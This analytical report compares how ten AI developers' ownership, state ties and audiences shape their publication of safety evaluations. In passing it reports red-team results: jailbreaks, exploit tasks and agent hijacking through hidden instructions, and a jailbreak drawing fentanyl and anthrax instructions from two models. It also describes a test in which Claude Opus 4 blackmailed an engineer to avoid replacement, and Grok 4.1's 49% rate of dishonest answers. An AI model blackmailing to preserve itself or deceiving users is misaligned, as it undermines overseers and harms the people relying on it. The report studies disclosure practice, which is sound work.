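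Pairs of companies that match on most traits are more informative. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described the ideal comparison, which he called the method of difference. If two cases are alike in everything except one factor, that factor must help explain why they turned out differently. No two AI developers come close to being that similar. Z.ai and Alibaba, for example, are both listed in Hong Kong and file their chatbots with the same regulator, but Alibaba's revenue is more than a thousand times larger.

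Following one company through a change in ownership is often better than comparing different companies, because its country and most of its staff stay the same. The ownership changes at Z.ai and xAI both allow this. The table summarises the ten developers compared here.

| Developer | Ownership | Main customers or users | State ties | Foreign exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Businesses, public bodies, programmers | City investment funds hold shares | Foreign programmers; American export restrictions |
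| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | Chatbot users, programmers | Needs approval for chatbots | Many foreign users, no foreign listing |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Shoppers, cloud customers | Needs approval for chatbots | Foreign shareholders and cloud customers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute | Researchers | State funding | Foreign research contacts |
| Anthropic | Private public benefit corporation | Businesses, programmers | Government customers | Large foreign sales |
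| Google | Listed; founders hold most votes | Advertisers, consumers, cloud customers | Government customers | Worldwide |
| Meta | Listed; founder holds most votes | Advertisers | Few | Worldwide |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, under the same founder | Consumers | Its parent is a government contractor | Worldwide |
| Mistral | Private | European businesses and public bodies | French public investment bank holds a stake | American and Dutch investors |
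| G42 | Private, with a state fund among its owners | Governments, businesses | Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser | Microsoft's investment; American chips |

### Four Chinese developers

#### Z.ai before August 2026

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Such a high valuation depends on investors' hopes for future models, so Z.ai has a good reason to publicise what its models can do.

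Z.ai promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework, but it is not among the twelve developers whose frameworks SaferAI rated. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, and SaferAI rated ten of them. The other six were Z.ai, Mistral, IBM, Samsung, Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. They include start-ups, large listed companies and a state body, so no single type of ownership explains their absence from the rating.

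The stock market listing did not bring an immediate change either. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, five months after listing. CAISI found that the company had reported no results for the model's hacking ability, its safeguards or the security of agents built on it.

CAISI ran its own tests, which it completed within about three weeks of the release:

- It gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, with and without publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of them.
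- It set ten longer tasks that required the model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model never refused.
- It asked sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.
- It hid instructions in emails, calendars and documents to try to take control of an agent. None of the publicly available attacks worked.

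CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, without any outer safeguards that Z.ai may apply to its hosted service. It tested the American models with their companies' outer safeguards in place. The comparison is a fair guide to what a user can get from each model, but it doesn't reliably show how well each company trained its model to refuse.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the testers.

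Some of these results would have made Z.ai look good. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested, and companies in the unravelling models publish such favourable results. Z.ai may not have run such tests, or may have thought customers cared more about coding scores.

#### The staged release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards, and that only selected partners could use it in the meantime. Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor its work. The company also planned to reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters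 that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to the German news article *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026). They came with a model card, *GLM-5.3* (Z.ai, 2026), that gives the model's scores on three hacking tests. Z.ai explains in detail how it ran the tests, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach. Readers cannot tell from the card how well the model's new safeguards work, because it has no figures for refusals, jailbreaks, biological risk or loss of control and does not describe what the two-week review found.

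Z.ai probably reported its hacking scores honestly. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a working attack, and CAISI measured 21.4%. Z.ai combined results over three attempts at each task, which would tend to raise its score. Its claims about coding were less reliable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's newer models, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than an older Anthropic model on an unpublished test that it could not have seen in training.

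However, a high hacking score also advertises the model. Z.ai used its scores to present GLM-5.3 as a rival to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, and security companies are potential customers. Disclosing a dangerous capability therefore hurts Z.ai less than disclosing a weak safeguard. The company also calls the capability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. Both can be true, but someone who read only the card would probably think the skill was accidental.

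The delay gave Z.ai time to work on safeguards and gave defenders a short head start. It could not give Z.ai lasting control, as the company acknowledged when it announced the model. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its refusals, and Hugging Face later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

The licence gives Z.ai a little more influence over law-abiding companies. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that some businesses hosting the model for others must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a threshold. Cornelißen agrees that the licence is not the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it is the MIT licence, but the article may mix up two models, since it gives the model 320 billion parameters and the model's page lists 753 billion.

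Z.ai also published a ledger of flaws that its models had found in other people's software. The ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 confidential. Confidentiality is normal while programmers write a fix, but outsiders could check only about 2% of the total. The company later took the ledger down, as Colville reported.

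#### Why Z.ai delayed the weights

Several audiences could have mattered to Z.ai. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, and a visible review might have helped Z.ai make its case to foreign governments and customers. Baptista and Chen point out that the company's language resembled that of Anthropic's limited-access programme for Mythos, which suggests imitation. Investors are a less likely audience for the safety measures. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai's shares fell nearly 4% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price movement could have many causes.

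Chinese officials might have asked for the delay. Tech Policy Press' *will china crack down on open weight models* argues that officials did not see the open release of GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, which makes official pressure somewhat less likely. But GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, so officials may have judged it differently.

Chinese regulators' priorities may also help explain why Z.ai's card covers only one danger. Asia Society reports that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win their support. That may be changing. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the country's AI regulator has flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

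#### DeepSeek

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes the fund's money as coming without conditions, so DeepSeek had no outside shareholders who might ask it for safety information. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025 with a paper about how it had trained the model, but without a safety evaluation.

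On 17 September 2025, 240 days later, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. The supplementary material compares R1 with other companies' models on standard safety tests, in several languages and under jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and claimed that the model was safer with the company's risk control system. According to *Nature*'s news service, DeepSeek added details about safety in response to referees' comments.

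This is one of the clearest cases for the audience account. The company, its owner and the model were the same in September as in January. But DeepSeek now faced readers who asked about safety and could refuse it the publication it wanted in a prestigious journal. It then published results that included an unflattering comparison with its rivals. Customers had been using R1 for eight months by then, so the disclosure was useful to researchers but very late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model.

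DeepSeek also describes automatic filters and human review of its training data in the general document that mentions its safety tests, according to Arab48. The company admits there that it cannot guarantee its models will not produce false information.

#### Alibaba

If foreign investors reliably made AI developers publish safety results, Alibaba should be among the most open companies in China, because its shares have traded in New York since 2014 and in Hong Kong since 2019. It also signed the Chinese industry's commitments of December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) summarises these as promising greater transparency.

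Alibaba has been inconsistent in publishing safety results. When it released Qwen2 in June 2024, it published a table of how often the model gave harmful answers to requests involving crime, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy, next to figures for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its technical report on Qwen3, in May 2025, had no comparable table. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screens requests and answers for harmful content, along with results on how well it worked. Alibaba therefore had staff who could measure safety and was willing to publish their work, at least for a product whose purpose was safety.

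Alibaba had a foreign listing throughout, so the listing cannot explain why the table disappeared. The listing rules also require companies to tell investors about other matters, such as lawsuits and export controls, as Z.ai's prospectus does. American rules are lighter for foreign companies than for domestic ones.

DeepSeek is a useful comparison because its models and Alibaba's had similar weaknesses. Lingua Sinica reports that an English-language jailbreak about three years old got both DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. DeepSeek had published a jailbreak rate for its model, and customers could find a comparable figure for one of Alibaba's models in DeepSeek's paper.

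#### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with state support, builds a family of open models called Intern. In July 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. The framework covers misuse of AI (for cyberattacks or biological weapons, for example), loss of control, accidents and wider harm to society.

For each danger, the framework asks a developer to consider where the model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which capability would make that harm possible. The developer then compares the model with two thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that is too high to accept. They create three zones:

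1. In the green zone, the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
2. In the yellow zone, it must strengthen the safeguards and restrict how people use the model.
3. In the red zone, it must suspend development, deployment or both.

Suppose a model can explain parts of a dangerous laboratory procedure to a beginner but makes serious mistakes in the rest. It might be in the yellow zone, so the developer could limit the relevant functions to vetted scientists. If the next version could guide a beginner through the whole procedure, it would probably cross the red line.

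The laboratory also tested Chinese and American models and published the results in the same month. It placed none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of them on biological and chemical risks. It named the models it tested, whereas CAICT, another state institute, has kept most of its results anonymous.

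The laboratory risks less by being open than Alibaba would. It has few sales to lose, many of the results concern other organisations' models, and the framework is advice to the whole industry as much as a promise about the laboratory's own conduct. Openness also gives the laboratory a reputation among foreign researchers. So the framework doesn't show that a state-owned company with a commercial chatbot would be equally open.

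#### The rules these four companies break

Alibaba's New York listing is the best counterexample to the rule that a foreign listing leads companies to disclose safety information. Z.ai's Hong Kong listing is a weaker one because Hong Kong is part of China, though it has its own securities law and attracts foreign investors. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing and publishes safety information, which refutes the rule that state-backed developers stay silent.

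DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's safety for the model's first eight months, then published bad results in the *Nature* paper. Its owner did not change in that time, so private ownership alone cannot explain either decision. This counts against a rule that private companies keep quiet because they have no shareholders to answer to, and equally against a rule that they publish bad results because they have no share price to protect.

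### Four American developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI work in the same country and language and recruit from the same pool of researchers. Before 2026 no American law required them to publish a system card, so their 2025 records allow a fairly clean comparison of voluntary disclosure. The table shows what each company did with a major model that year.

| Model | Launch | First model card | Delay | What was missing at first |
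|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May | None | Little |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days | Any safety document at launch; most test details until June |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 5 April | None | Figures for dangerous-capability tests; a technical report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 days | Any safety document at launch |

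xAI's delay happens to match the median for the late Chinese results in the SemiAnalysis count.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic can appoint a majority of the company's board. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before companies promised at the Seoul summit to write such documents.

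Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, about 120 pages long, included an embarrassing test result. In an invented scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to replace it was having an affair, and it usually tried to blackmail him. The result made headlines for weeks. In the simplest economic model, a company would omit such a result, but Anthropic's reputation depends partly on finding these problems. Investors and customers who choose the company for that reason might see the result as evidence of good testing.

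Public benefit status alone does not make a company publish safety information. Elon Musk also set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, in Nevada. The company published no safety tests for its first Grok models and had dropped the status by May 2024. Directors of such a company must consider the public, but the law does not require them to publish test results.

#### Google

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has many shareholders, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold special shares that give them just over half the votes. In this respect it resembles Meta more than Microsoft, so treating Google as an ordinary listed company and Meta as a founder-controlled one would be misleading.

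Google had published dangerous-capability tests for earlier Gemini models. In March 2025 it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, saying the release was experimental, but within a week anyone with a free account could use the model. The first model card was short, and a fuller technical report followed in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

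When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card on launch day and a separate report on dangerous capabilities the same month. Alphabet's ownership had not changed since March. By November the company had faced the open letter, signed the EU Code of Practice and knew that California's law would take effect in six weeks, so its improvement fits both legitimacy theory and regulatory pressure.

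#### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg has controlled most of Meta's votes since before it built large language models, and the amount of safety information Meta publishes has risen and fallen under his control. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1 described experiments in which volunteers attempted hacking tasks or planned chemical and biological attacks, some with the model's help and some without. Meta found no significant benefit from the model.

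In the model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta wrote that it had examined similar dangers but gave only its conclusions. Meta's ownership had not changed in the previous year, but Llama 4 received poor reviews, and Meta reorganised its AI division within months. Staff may have had less time to write because they were hurrying to catch up with rivals, though Meta has never confirmed this.

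#### xAI

xAI has gone through more changes of ownership than the other three companies, which makes it the best American case for following one developer over time:

- May 2024: xAI had dropped its public benefit status by this time.
- March 2025: It merged with X, Musk's social network.
- August 2025: It published its final safety framework, three months after its own deadline, and a card for Grok 4.
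- September and November 2025: It released Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 with cards at launch.
- February 2026: SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought it.

xAI's main improvement in disclosure came in August 2025, some months after one change of ownership and some months before the next. It came about five weeks after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card, and about three weeks after xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU Code. Criticism and European regulation are therefore more plausible explanations than ownership. Because xAI had already begun publishing cards at launch in 2025, any cards it published in 2026 are weaker evidence that California's law had an effect.

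The cards contained some useful numbers. For example, xAI reported that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 gave dishonest answers 49% of the time, just under the 50% limit that its framework set until June 2026.

xAI was private, like Anthropic, but published little in its first two years, so private ownership cannot be the reason for Anthropic's openness. A founder's control cannot explain Meta's retreat or xAI's improvement either, because Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge before and after those changes. Founder control may still make changes faster or larger, since nobody can overrule the founder, but testing that idea would require many more companies.

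### Mistral and G42

#### Mistral

Mistral is a private company in Paris. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder, and France's public investment bank holds a smaller stake. Many of Mistral's customers are European companies and public bodies that want an alternative to American suppliers.

In 2023 Mistral wrote in the description of its first chat model that the model had no moderation mechanisms. That sentence honestly told customers something important. But Mistral has since published little about dangerous capabilities. According to SaferAI's rating, it had no safety framework, although it had signed the Seoul commitments. It also came last in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, even though it had signed the whole EU Code.

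Mistral has disclosed more about its environmental impact, a subject that matters to its home audience. In July 2025 it published a study of its Large 2 model, conducted with a French consultancy and the state's environment agency. The study estimated that training and 18 months of use had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and few of Mistral's rivals had published anything as complete. The study, though not a safety disclosure, suggests that Mistral's silence about other dangers does not come from general secrecy.

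Mistral's customers may also ask about different risks. A French ministry that chooses Mistral to keep its data in Europe will want to know where the servers are and who can read its documents, but it may never ask whether the model could help a chemist make a nerve agent.

Mistral is under strict safety regulation but has a poor record of publishing safety information. It may have told the AI Office more than it has published.

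#### G42

G42, in Abu Dhabi, has the opposite record. It published a frontier safety framework even though its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the sovereign fund Mubadala is a shareholder. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the framework alongside those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

G42 has also helped to publish test results. In September 2025, it and a state university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model. The technical report gave safety scores in four areas, with the lowest in cybersecurity and data protection. The developers could have published only the average, which would have hidden that weakness.

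G42 depends heavily on the United States for chips and capital. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. G42 signed the Seoul commitments the next month and published its framework in February 2025, weeks after the US government had proposed new limits on chip exports to most countries, including the Emirates. A framework in the same format as American companies' policies could help persuade American officials that G42 was a safe buyer of chips. The timing fits this explanation, but G42 has not given it as the reason.

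The Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon models, is also in Abu Dhabi. It has even stronger ties to the state than G42 and signed the same commitments at Seoul, but it is not among the developers with a framework in SaferAI's rating. State backing alone therefore cannot explain why G42 published one. G42's American partners might be the reason, since a research institute that gives its models away has fewer foreign investors to reassure. But SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, and it is unclear from this comparison whether G42 would have published one without that help.
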